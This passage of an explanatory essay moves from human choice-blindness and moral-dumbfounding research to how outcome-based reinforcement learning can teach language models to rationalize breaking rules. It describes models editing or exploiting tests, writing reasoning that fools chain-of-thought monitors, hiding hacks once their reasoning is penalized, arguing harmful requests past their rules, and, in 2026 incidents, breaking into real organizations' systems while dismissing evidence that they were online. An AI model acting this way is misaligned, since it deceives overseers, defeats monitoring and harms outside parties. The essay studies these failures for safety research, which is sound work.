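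A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, gave less clear results. Participants mentioned 60% of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 29% of the rest. Their pupils widened even for swaps they neither mentioned nor identified. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Or their brains may have registered the mismatch without their becoming aware of it.

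Grassi and colleagues think their results seriously challenge choice blindness in general. The results do show that participants' silence is poor evidence that they noticed nothing, and that the 2005 figures probably overstate the effect. The 2005 interview could have missed people who did not want to admit noticing, since only those who said they had noticed something went on to sort the photographs. But unreported noticing doesn't easily explain why many participants in that study were surprised, and sometimes disbelieving, when they learned about the trick. People also have less reason to suspect a sleight of hand than a computer that makes the same error eight times.

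Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found subtler signs that people partly notice when their answers have been switched. They ran an online political survey in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election and moved some of the participants' answers to the other side of the scale. Participants then rated their confidence in the altered answers and said whether they wanted to change them. They left 55% unchanged, and their confidence in these averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for genuine answers of similar strength.

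The researchers call this "unconscious detection of self-deception". A simpler explanation is that people were aware of some doubt but did not think it worth changing the answer. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because a swap counted as detected only if the participant asked to change the answer.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80% of the swaps. This suggests that people can often recover information about a choice that they don't use when simply asked why they made it. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better introspection and how much from better memory, because describing a choice in detail also makes it easier to remember.

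### Do the invented reasons last?

Several studies suggest that people's preferences don't return to normal once the experimenter stops asking, as they should if people were only playing along. In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues had participants choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. If a swap had led participants to believe they had chosen a face they originally rejected, they were more likely to choose it the second time and rated it as more attractive when they saw it alone.

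Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect on political opinions in 2018. They altered participants' survey answers, then asked one group only to confirm the altered answers and another to argue for them as well. A week later, both groups' opinions had shifted toward the false answers, but the shift was considerably larger in the group that had argued. Giving reasons therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of believing a false record.

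Altered answers do not always change people's later choices. Rieznik and colleagues ended their survey by telling participants that their answers placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5% then changed their voting intention, compared with 4% in a control group whose answers had not been altered, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a smaller version on the streets of Buenos Aires, no supporter of either candidate switched. An earlier Swedish study had found that such feedback did change voting intentions. Grassi and colleagues cite two other studies that cast doubt on whether swaps change preferences, and suggest that people may simply change their minds when they had little preference to begin with.

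People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an outcome they wanted. In Vogel, Hall and colleagues' *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), participants did this because they had reached the outcome through an incorrect action, and the rejection also changed their later preferences. People's beliefs about what they did can apparently override what they wanted, even when they can see the outcome.

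### Moral judgments without reasons

In the choice blindness experiments, people give reasons for a position that is not theirs. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described people who keep their own position after they have no reasons left for it, which they called moral dumbfounding. In their best-known example, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong and gave reasons such as the risk of birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many gave up the reasons but still said it was wrong, and some said they couldn't explain why.

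Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people construct reasons for them afterwards. If so, moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a judgment even when they can no longer give reasons for it, reveals post-hoc rationalization.

But participants are only dumbfounded if they accept that their reasons don't apply. Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many did not. They doubted, for example, that sibling incest could be as harmless as the story claimed. Many also thought that incest was wrong in itself, which the interviewer had not counted as a reason. Once the researchers counted these reasons, very few participants still seemed dumbfounded. On this account, participants had stopped defending their judgment because the conversation required them to accept the story, but they still held their original reasons.

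The moral survey also complicates Haidt's theory. Hall and colleagues note that their results seem to support it, because participants readily argued for positions they had not taken. But if strong intuitions drive moral judgment, a reversed statement should have felt wrong, and many participants did not notice the change. Deliberation may therefore contribute more to people's moral positions than the theory allows.

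### When are people right about themselves?

Most of these experiments involve trickery or causes that nobody would think of, so they can't measure how accurate people are in general. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied more ordinary decisions, such as choosing a home or a movie by comparing several features. In five studies, participants made choices and then reported how they thought they had made them. The researchers inferred each person's process from the pattern of choices, compared it with the person's own account, and found that people had substantial insight into how they chose.

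These results don't directly contradict Nisbett and Wilson, who expected people to be accurate when the real causes are visible and plausible, as the features of a home are. But the results count against the broader belief that people generally don't know why they choose as they do. Researchers often presume that biases operate outside awareness, but Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues note in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* that few studies have tested this directly.

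Choice blindness also weakens when people have more knowledge to draw on. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps, and another in which people noticed nearly every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating on an exam.

### Does confabulation need a motive?

Participants in the face experiment explained the choice that the evidence in front of them indicated they had made, and such evidence is usually reliable. Nobody had given them a reason to prefer the face they had rejected. A false account of a choice can therefore come from an ordinary attempt to explain it with the wrong information. The same applies to Claude's description of how it adds numbers, which is false but doesn't favor any particular sum.

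Participants may still have had motives that the experiments did not control, such as wanting to seem consistent, to avoid accusing the experimenter of a mistake, or to have an answer when asked. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants better odds in a raffle for choosing well and found no clear effect on how often they mentioned swaps. But the estimate was very imprecise, and the raffle rewarded good choices rather than honest explanations. To find out whether a motive shapes what people say about their choices, researchers would have to vary what participants gain from a particular explanation while keeping the swap the same.

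## How could rewarding outcomes teach a model to rationalize?

Reinforcement learning, unlike the choice blindness experiments, rewards some conclusions more than others. Developers often score only the model's final answer or action. This still trains the written reasoning that comes before it, because the algorithm makes all of a successful text more likely.

### How a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

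A model writes its reasoning first and its answer second, so the log-probability of the whole text has two parts:

log P(text) = log P(reasoning, given the prompt) + log P(answer, given the prompt and the reasoning).

Most RL on language models uses a policy gradient method. For each attempt, it moves the model's weights in proportion to

(R − average R) × gradient of log P(text).

Here R is the attempt's reward, and average R is the mean over several attempts at the same prompt. The gradient is the direction that raises the text's probability fastest. Training makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models this way with eight attempts per prompt. The reward multiplies the log-probabilities of both the reasoning and the answer, so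 the reasoning is reinforced or discouraged along with the answer, regardless of how good the reasoning is.

A single attempt gives little evidence about which of its features affected the reward. Over many attempts, features unrelated to reward appear about as often in failures as in successes, so training weakens them about as much as it strengthens them. The kinds of reasoning that tend to come before rewarded answers become more common.

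*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) tested this with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers measured how far one training step moved the model toward a "think" mode of responding. The score rose by 0.0075. When they shuffled the credit among the attempts at each question, so that it no longer matched the correct answers, the score fell by 0.0022. Giving every attempt equal credit barely changed it. The shift is small, but training usually takes hundreds of such steps. However, the experiment did not test whether the model's thinking was slanted.

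Developers usually want this effect. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a model receives the links of two separate chains, mixed together, and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The reward depends only on the last token. This reward provably leads transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to reason, but only with the right data. The same process would strengthen slanted reasoning if slanted reasoning preceded the rewarded answers.

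### A worked example

Suppose developers tell a coding agent not to edit the tests that check its work, but reward it whenever the tests pass. The problem is too hard for the agent to solve, so it can earn reward only by editing the tests. In its reasoning at the start of training, the agent either applies the rule, argues it away (for example, by deciding that the tests are outdated and that fixing them is part of the job), or ignores it and plans the edit. The numbers below are invented.

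| The model's reasoning | Starting probability, p | Chance that it leads to the rewarded violation, q | Push from training, p(q − J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.0468 |
| Argues the rule away | 0.08 | 0.60 | +0.0422 |
| Ignores the rule | 0.02 | 0.30 | +0.0046 |

J is the expected reward:

J = 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.072.

The last column gives the gradient of expected reward with respect to each style's logit, the raw score from which the model computes a probability. Raising one style's logit makes that style more likely and the others less likely, each in proportion to its current probability. The gradient is therefore the style's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, or p(q − J).

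Arguing the rule away gains probability about nine times as fast as ignoring it, because it starts out four times as common and its advantage over the average reward is 2.3 times as large. After one step of size 1, the three probabilities are about 0.892, 0.087 and 0.021. If training continued and the values of q stayed fixed, arguing the rule away would eventually replace the other two styles, even though nobody had rewarded the model for arguing or checked whether its arguments were good.

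Which behavior grows faster depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the model began by ignoring the rule 8% of the time and arguing it away 2% of the time, ignoring it would grow faster at first, with a push of 0.0197 compared with 0.0109 for arguing it away. Earlier training that makes a model reluctant to break rules openly may therefore make it more likely to learn to rationalize, provided that it already writes such arguments sometimes.

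### When the action stops following from the reasoning

The example's most important simplification is that q never changes. In real training, the same update also changes what the model does after each kind of reasoning. It can teach the model to apply the rule in writing and then break it.

If each style has its own logit for the violation, the push on that logit is p × q × (1 − q). This is 0.0192 after reasoning that argues the rule away and 0.0176 after reasoning that applies it. The second push is nearly as large because the model reasons by applying the rule so often that even rare violations after such reasoning earn a noticeable share of the reward. If training raised the chance of a violation after rule-applying reasoning from 2% to 50%, the average reward would be 0.504, and the push toward arguing the rule away would fall from 0.0422 to 0.0077. The model would then have little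 to gain from rationalizing, and its reasoning would be even-handed but unfaithful.

Yan and Hewitt found something close to this. They trained three open models on three tasks, giving one copy of each model a reward that matched the instructions and another copy a reward that contradicted them. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and the second copy earned reward only by exceeding it. In another, it scored two responses that people liked equally, and earned the most by favoring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it had to write programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

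By the end, the copies with the contradictory reward followed it instead of the instructions in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these violations. In the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times the allowed length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

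The trained models' reasoning in the word-limit task still affected the outcome. When Yan and Hewitt gave this reasoning to an untrained copy of the model, the copy exceeded the limit about as often as when they gave it reasoning that openly stated the aim of exceeding the limit. The trained models' reasoning listed many topics to cover, which was enough to produce a long answer. Training can therefore steer reasoning toward the rewarded result without making the model admit or defend the aim.

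These rewards were cruder than most real ones because they contradicted the instructions on every prompt. But Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, report a similar pattern with rewards that merely had loopholes. In one of their tasks, a math checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the prompt hinted at this. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the loophole. This happened in two of their three tasks without any reward or penalty on the reasoning.

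The worked example also treats training as smoother than it is. With eight attempts per prompt, 55% of the groups of eight would contain no violation. Every attempt in such a group would earn the same reward, so the group would not change the model. A rare style of reasoning may therefore disappear or become common by chance.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which lowers the score when the model drifts too far from its starting behavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom told models about loopholes in a programming task and asked them not to use the loopholes, but the models learned to exploit them during RL. The model's reasoning matched its actions in the run without a KL penalty but not in the run with one. Perhaps the penalty kept the reasoning similar to the original while the reward changed the actions. With only two runs to compare, the difference could also be due to chance.

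### A judge that can be persuaded

Many tasks have no test or answer key, so developers use a judge to score the output. The judge may be another language model, or a reward model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a flawed judge might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. They also warn that training can teach a model to exploit superficial features that tend to win approval, such as an authoritative tone.

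An argument can make a judge of this kind more likely to approve of an action afterwards, so it can help even if it doesn't change what the model does. With an automatic test, an argument helps only if it makes the model more likely to take the rewarded action.

Suppose the coding agent still earns reward only for breaking the rule, but a judge must now accept the violation. The judge reads the agent's reasoning and accepts 80% of violations when the agent has argued the rule away, but only 10% otherwise. The push toward arguing is now 0.0351, while the push toward ignoring the rule becomes slightly negative. The push toward breaking the rule after applying it in writing falls from 0.0176 to 0.0018, because the judge usually notices the contradiction and refuses the reward.

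Training with a persuadable judge should therefore produce more rationalization than training with an automatic test, and less reasoning that is unrelated to the action. The model should also learn arguments that suit the judge, so changing the judge during training should change which arguments it uses. If the judge sees only the final response, the pressure to persuade applies to the explanation given there, and the hidden reasoning changes only to the extent that it helps produce that explanation.

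### Penalties on the written reasoning

Developers who find bad reasoning may try to train it away. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that Baker and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) and found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can preserve the unwanted behavior while making it harder to recognize in the text.

In the coding example, suppose the developers deduct 0.6 whenever the reasoning argues the rule away or ignores it. Both styles then become less common. Training still pushes the model just as strongly toward applying the rule in writing and then breaking it, because that combination isn't penalized. The table compares this case with the other two, assuming the same step size for every logit.

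| What training pushes on | Automatic test | Persuadable judge | Automatic test with a penalty on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the rule | −0.0468 | −0.0349 | +0.0072 |
| Arguing the rule away | +0.0422 | +0.0351 | −0.0010 |
| Ignoring the rule | +0.0046 | −0.0002 | −0.0062 |
| Breaking the rule after applying it in writing | +0.0176 | +0.0018 | +0.0176 |

However, if the monitor penalizes reasoning that ignores the rule but misses clever arguments against it, the push toward arguing the rule away is 0.0432, slightly more than with no penalty. A penalty on reasoning can therefore lead a model to stay silent or to rationalize, depending on what the monitor misses.

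Anwar and colleagues tested this pressure by adding a reward for reasoning that a monitor judged free of hacking. In all three tasks, the monitor became worse at detecting hacking than when models trained on the task reward alone. In a programming task, the model hacked less for about the first 400 steps, then learned to mislead the monitor and went back to hacking. The reasoning could also look more thorough while revealing less about the hack. Another model rated its completeness from 0 to 4, and with the added reward the average rose from 0.8 to 1.7 in the programming task and from 2.1 to 3.3 in the math task, but hardly changed in the third.

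The same pressure can arise by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not feed into any production model. During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

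In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other run. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks. The figures don't show what it wrote before the hacks it didn't mention, which could have been a justification or nothing relevant.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. The reward function could therefore have penalized particular kinds of reasoning, though the exposure doesn't establish that it did.

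OpenAI has committed to not applying optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, as Korbak, Carroll and Baker note in announcing new tests of how well models can control their reasoning. Under such a policy, training doesn't penalize the reasoning directly, but rewarding outcomes still trains it.

### When should no rationalization appear?

Training should not produce rationalization when following the rule earns as much reward as breaking it. In the worked example, if every style of reasoning earned the same reward, q would equal J in each row and every push would be zero. Training also should not produce rationalization if an automatic test provides the reward and the model is equally likely to break the rule whatever it writes. The arguments would then not affect the reward, so training would not favor them.

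Training also can't strengthen arguments that the model never writes. This suggests that developers could estimate the risk before training by sampling many responses and counting how often the model argues against its instructions. But a low count wouldn't rule out rationalization later, since other changes during training may make such arguments more common.

A model can rationalize breaking a rule only if the rule is in its prompt or was in its earlier training. Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt in one experiment, and two of the three models still wrote overlong answers that the monitor mostly failed to predict from their reasoning. Those models can't have been rationalizing a breach of a limit they had never seen, so poor monitoring results alone are not evidence of rationalization. When instructions do conflict with a trained tendency, rationalization should occur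 whichever tendency was trained, and Howe and Carroll found motivated reasoning both in models trained toward safe choices and in models trained toward risky ones.

If a reward depends only on outcomes, a model has no reason to keep rationalizing when openly admitting the violation works just as well. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a model that learned to exploit faulty programming tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote an object that would count as equal to anything. At step 40 of training, it presented this as a way to ensure that the output matched the target. At step 80, it was unsure whether the trick counted as a solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it.

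One illustrative case can't show how common the sequence is, but this one suggests that rationalization may be a temporary stage when training rewards only the outcome. If training uses a persuadable judge or penalizes open admissions, the last step would lower the model's reward, so rationalization should last longer.

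## Do models trained toward a behavior argue for it?

Researchers have tested this by training a model toward a behavior, giving it a rule against that behavior, and reading what it writes before it breaks the rule. The phrase "RL-induced motivated reasoning" comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Some users gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habits, and the model learned to do so. When the researchers gave it a scratchpad to reason in, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

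Williams and colleagues read examples but did not measure how often this happened. They speculated that the model had absorbed the justifications it gave to users. Carroll, one of the study's two lead authors, later measured the effect with Howe.

### Training first, rule second

Howe and Carroll trained the same Llama model in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, the model advised someone on a choice, and they rewarded it for recommending the safe option in one setting, the risky option in another, the immediate payoff in the third and the delayed payoff in the fourth. After training, they tested each model on about 60 new prompts, adding a constitution that asked for the opposite behavior.

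In every setting, the models followed the constitution less as training went on, and their reasoning became more strained. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people, which would raise awareness and help combat racism.

The copies trained toward safe options and the copies trained toward risky ones both argued for what training had rewarded, so the cause can't just be a feature of arguments for risk.

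These runs don't rule out that RL made the models worse at reasoning in general, or more likely to ignore instructions of any kind. In all five settings, the constitution opposed the training. Giving each copy a constitution that agreed with its training would help show whether the strained reasoning comes from the conflict or from the training alone.

### Answering before consulting the rules

In the four choice settings, the prompt instructed the model to say what it believed the right answer was, work through the constitution step by step, and then give its final answer. This order encourages post-hoc rationalization because, once a model has written that the safe option is best, that statement is part of its input while it considers each principle.

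Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in one response, so its first answer can already take into account that it will have to follow the constitution. The problem remains, because the first answer can still influence the reasoning that follows.

The prompt stayed the same throughout training, so it can't by itself explain why motivated reasoning increased. Howe and Carroll also tried a version that told the model to follow the constitution without stating an answer first. The models complied more on average, but in most settings their compliance still fell over training. Motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on the answer-first prompt, but that prompt probably made it look larger.

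### Grading the reasoning

Howe and Carroll used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to measure motivated reasoning. They gave it the constitution, the user's prompt and the reasoning of the model being evaluated, along with an explanation of motivated reasoning and a list of warning signs, such as logical jumps and vague statements. It rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated).

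One of the two researchers rated 50 of the same examples. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When they grouped the scores into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge therefore applies the scale much as a researcher would, at least in the single setting and training round behind the 50 examples. But the judge and the researcher may have shared a bias. Both could usually tell from the reasoning which option the model was heading toward, and both knew the constitution opposed it. If a forbidden conclusion makes the reasoning behind it look worse, scores will rise whenever disobedience does. Howe and Carroll note that the two closely tracked each other. Logical jumps and vague statements can also be signs of ordinary bad reasoning rather than motivated reasoning. A stricter check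 would give the judge arguments of equal quality for permitted and forbidden conclusions and compare its scores.

### Arguments that fool a monitor

Howe and Carroll's monitoring experiment depends less on such judgments. In the choice settings, anyone can check whether the model recommended the option that the constitution asked for. The monitor, an untrained copy of the same Llama model, judged whether each response followed the spirit of the constitution, once from the final answer alone and once with the reasoning included. The number of violations that it caught from the answer alone but approved with the reasoning included rose over training in all five settings.

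The same monitor had caught these violations without reading the reasoning, so its mistakes can't come simply from misunderstanding the task. But the rising count of mistakes doesn't show that the arguments became more persuasive. The models broke the constitution more often later in training, so the count would have risen even if the reasoning had persuaded the monitor at a constant rate. The count also omits violations that the monitor caught only because it read the reasoning.

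When Howe and Carroll used a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the monitor, the reasoning fooled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, and this number did not rise over training. In one case where the monitor was fooled, the constitution required the greatest long-term benefit, but the trained model recommended the immediate payoff. It played down the principle about creating value by writing "I may not even need it in a year", and the monitor accepted this.

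Developers often use small monitors because large ones are slower and more expensive. A small monitor could send suspicious cases to a larger one, but Howe and Carroll point out that it is unlikely to do so when the monitored model's reasoning has already led it to classify the case as acceptable.

### When the rules come from training

Howe and Carroll put the rules in the prompt, but developers also train models to follow principles, a practice researchers call character training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied what happens when a model learns both the rules and the rule-breaking behavior through training.

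The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The original model didn't have the last two preferences, so the researchers could use them to see how well the training had worked. They trained the model first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers that applied them, and finally with RL that rewarded following them. The trained model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies.

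The researchers then used RL to reward the model for answering harmful requests written as math problems and penalize it for answering the same requests written in plain language. The judges that assigned the reward never saw the reasoning, so the model could not use it to persuade them. For comparison, they gave the original gpt-oss-20b the same RL, and they tested all the models on 313 new requests.

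| | Original gpt-oss-20b | Character-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in math form that got a harmful answer after 60 steps | 82% | 60% |
| The same after 120 steps | 92% | 85–91% |
| Harmful answers preceded by an argument that the rules did not apply | 34% | 92% |
| Seriously harmful answers where the reasoning called the request harmful or asked whether to answer | 24% | 86% |
| Of those, answers where the reasoning narrowed the rule | 25% | 72% |

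The last three rows are for models after 120 steps. By then, character training had little effect on how often the models gave harmful answers, but a large effect on their reasoning. For example, when a request involved fraud, one model cited "Rule 5", the rule against harm, and concluded it did not apply because the crime was non-lethal. All the constitutions stated that rewording a harmful request does not make it harmless. One also contained the sentence "Arguments for an exception, however compelling, are addressed to the wrong party."

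Further training in general doesn't explain most of the harmful answers. When the researchers replaced the harmful math problems with harmless requests, the rate of harmful answers rose only to about 8%, the original model's rate before RL.

### What the 92% measures

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labeled the reasoning in this experiment. It saw the request and the reasoning but not the answer, and had to support each label with a quotation. The 92% includes reasoning that did at least one of four things:

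- decided that no rule covered the request
- treated the request as hypothetical and therefore acceptable
- claimed that adding a disclaimer made it acceptable to answer
- gave some other reason why answering was allowed

The researchers did not count merely noting that the request looked like a math problem. They separately counted promises to give only a high-level answer.

Claude Opus 4.8 relabeled 250 of the answers and agreed closely with the first judge (kappa 0.88). The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, though both judges followed the same instructions. The labels are more concrete than a score for how genuine the reasoning seems, because anyone can check whether the text says that a rule doesn't apply. But the labels don't show whether the argument led to the answer.

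Part of the gap between 34% and 92% probably comes from the character training, whose example answers included reasoning that explicitly discussed the constitution. The later RL changed the answers, but the models still tended to discuss the rules first. A model that mentions a rule and then breaks it is likely to write something to reconcile the two. The original gpt-oss-20b often just treated the request as an optimization problem.

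However, the last row of the table shows that a gap remains even when the reasoning raises the issue. This fits the worked example in the previous section, where a model reluctant to openly break rules learned to argue them away faster than to ignore them.

In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the original gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests only when the user first claimed to be one of its graders and to prefer full answers. By the end of training, the model cited the grader's preference as a reason to answer before 94% of its harmful answers. This is a bad reason to answer, but it is close to the real cause, because training had rewarded harmful answers only when that claim was present. A math problem contains no such reason for answering, which may be why the models in the main experiment drew their reasons from elsewhere.

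### Explaining the rules and repeating them

Models might argue less with rules if they understood the reasons for them. Khursheed and colleagues report that Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by comparing rules alone with the same rules plus an explanation of the values behind them. Explaining the values reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them.

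Khursheed and colleagues made a similar comparison. One of their constitutions gave no reasons for the rules, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third appealed to America's interests. After RL, all three models argued the harm rule away about equally often and in the same way.

The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues did not go on to reward their models for breaking the rules after testing them, so good explanations may help until training rewards a loophole. The explanation in the third constitution may also have been less effective, because it justified avoiding harm mainly as a way to protect America's reputation in AI. Khursheed and colleagues ran the character training only once for each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

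Another possibility is that the models forgot their rules. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with two kinds of reminder after 60 steps of RL. One, putting the constitution back in the prompt, reduced harmful answers in all 12 trained models, but most of the effect of RL remained.

The other reminder was a prefill that began the model's reasoning with a promise to check the request against its constitution. The control was a neutral prefill with only a promise to restate the problem. In 524 of 3,458 comparisons, the model refused with the constitution prefill but answered with the neutral one, and in 153 it did the opposite. The constitution prefill therefore reduced how often the model answered by about 11 percentage points, which suggests that forgetting can explain only part of the behavior.

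*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides more evidence against forgetting as the explanation. The researchers trained four models on programming tasks with exploitable tests, and in some runs the prompt prohibited exploiting them. The prohibition delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it. The models' reasoning often presented the hacks as efforts to avoid hacking. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could still identify these techniques as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

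### Do the arguments hide reward hacking?

Khursheed and colleagues also trained models in coding environments where cheating could earn reward. They then gave the models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the training raised the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate from 3% to 38%. The two character-trained models they tested reached 52% and 13%, but repeated runs of the same training varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. Adding rewards for following their constitution in ordinary conversations to this training did not reduce the models' cheating on the coding tasks.

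Three Claude models of different sizes then monitored the transcripts. On a second set of tasks, taken from real software projects, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. The researchers found that most of this gap came from differences in which tasks each model cheated on, rather than from better arguments helping the models get away with cheating. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught the character-trained models about as often as the original.

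Showing the reasoning to the two larger monitors made no difference. For the smallest, Haiku 4.5, it lowered the share of hacks caught on one set of tasks and raised it on the other. These results don't reproduce Howe and Carroll's finding that reasoning increasingly fools a small monitor. However, a coding monitor can also inspect the code, which shows more of what the model did than a one-line recommendation does.

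In *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*, Colognese and Ward (2026) trained models to have characters for, against or neutral toward cheating, then rewarded them for reward hacking and compared the results. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the anti-cheating models that learned to hack showed more motivated reasoning and more hacks that did not appear in their reasoning. A character that opposes cheating may therefore encourage a model both to rationalize hacks and to leave them unmentioned. A monitor that looks for arguments against the rules would catch only the rationalized hacks.

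### Rationalizing without practice

Rewarding an answer can also strengthen the reasoning that leads to it, as the previous section explained, and *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing incentives. But some of these models rationalized even though their training never rewarded that kind of reasoning.

Williams and colleagues trained their model without a chain of thought and added the scratchpad only afterwards, so training can't have strengthened the arguments it wrote there. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) found something similar without using RL. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Chua's team fine-tuned models on malicious examples that contained no reasoning, and the models rationalized their misbehavior when the team switched reasoning back on. Howe and Carroll's models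 did write reasoning during training, but they didn't see the constitution until afterwards, so they could not have practiced arguing against it.

Models can also learn to rationalize from each other. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, fine-tuned three small models on the outputs of a model that favored gambles and sometimes rationalized choosing them. All three learned to rationalize too. This could happen even when the training examples were dilemmas that allowed either choice, so there was no rule to argue against. Developers who train a model on another model's outputs could pass on the habit without using RL themselves, and checking those outputs for broken rules might not reveal it.

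A simple explanation would cover all four results. In most human writing, the reasoning that comes before a conclusion supports it. If a model has learned to write like people and then acquires a strong tendency toward some answer, it may write reasoning that supports that answer, including reasons why a rule against it doesn't apply. RL on the reasoning could strengthen this habit but may not be needed to create it. If so, avoiding rewards for bad reasoning won't be enough to prevent rationalization, because training that changes only the answers can also produce it.

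### Small models and deliberate conflicts

The two most detailed experiments used small models, with 8 billion parameters in Howe and Carroll's and about 20 billion in Khursheed and colleagues'. Howe and Carroll trained each model once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They also mention trying many other runs and prompts that they did not report. Khursheed and colleagues repeated their RL several times from most starting points, so the gap between 92% and 34% is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but they tested only one model family.

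The researchers also created the conflicts on purpose. Howe and Carroll acknowledge that a leading developer is unlikely to train on data that consistently contradicts the rules it will use later, and ask what would happen if only 5% of the data contradicted them. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, harmful answers could earn the reward when the prompt was in math form, as half of the prompts in each batch were.

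Williams and colleagues provide evidence that rarer conflicts in training can still have a strong effect, as long as the model can tell when they apply. Even when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize and exploit them while behaving well with the rest. The scratchpad reasoning in the paper came from a model trained with 10% of users rewarding such behavior. The researchers gave it the same user twice, changing only the character traits, and its reasoning justified harmful advice for the version that seemed easy to influence.

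Howe and Carroll also chose tasks that their model could answer without reasoning. They leave open whether motivated reasoning would be less common when a model needs its chain of thought to solve the problem. It might be less common, because distorted reasoning would then be more likely to produce a wrong answer and lose the reward.

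## How did frontier models explain away evidence in the 2026 security incidents?

In the training experiments, researchers used small models and created the conflicts on purpose. In 2026, some of Anthropic's most capable models reasoned in a similar way in a situation nobody had planned. Anthropic was testing them with security exercises in which a model has to retrieve data from a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

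Anthropic identified four such incidents. In two of them, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model of similar ability found evidence that they were on the real internet, but mostly wrote that they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 assumed the same about an outsider's machine.

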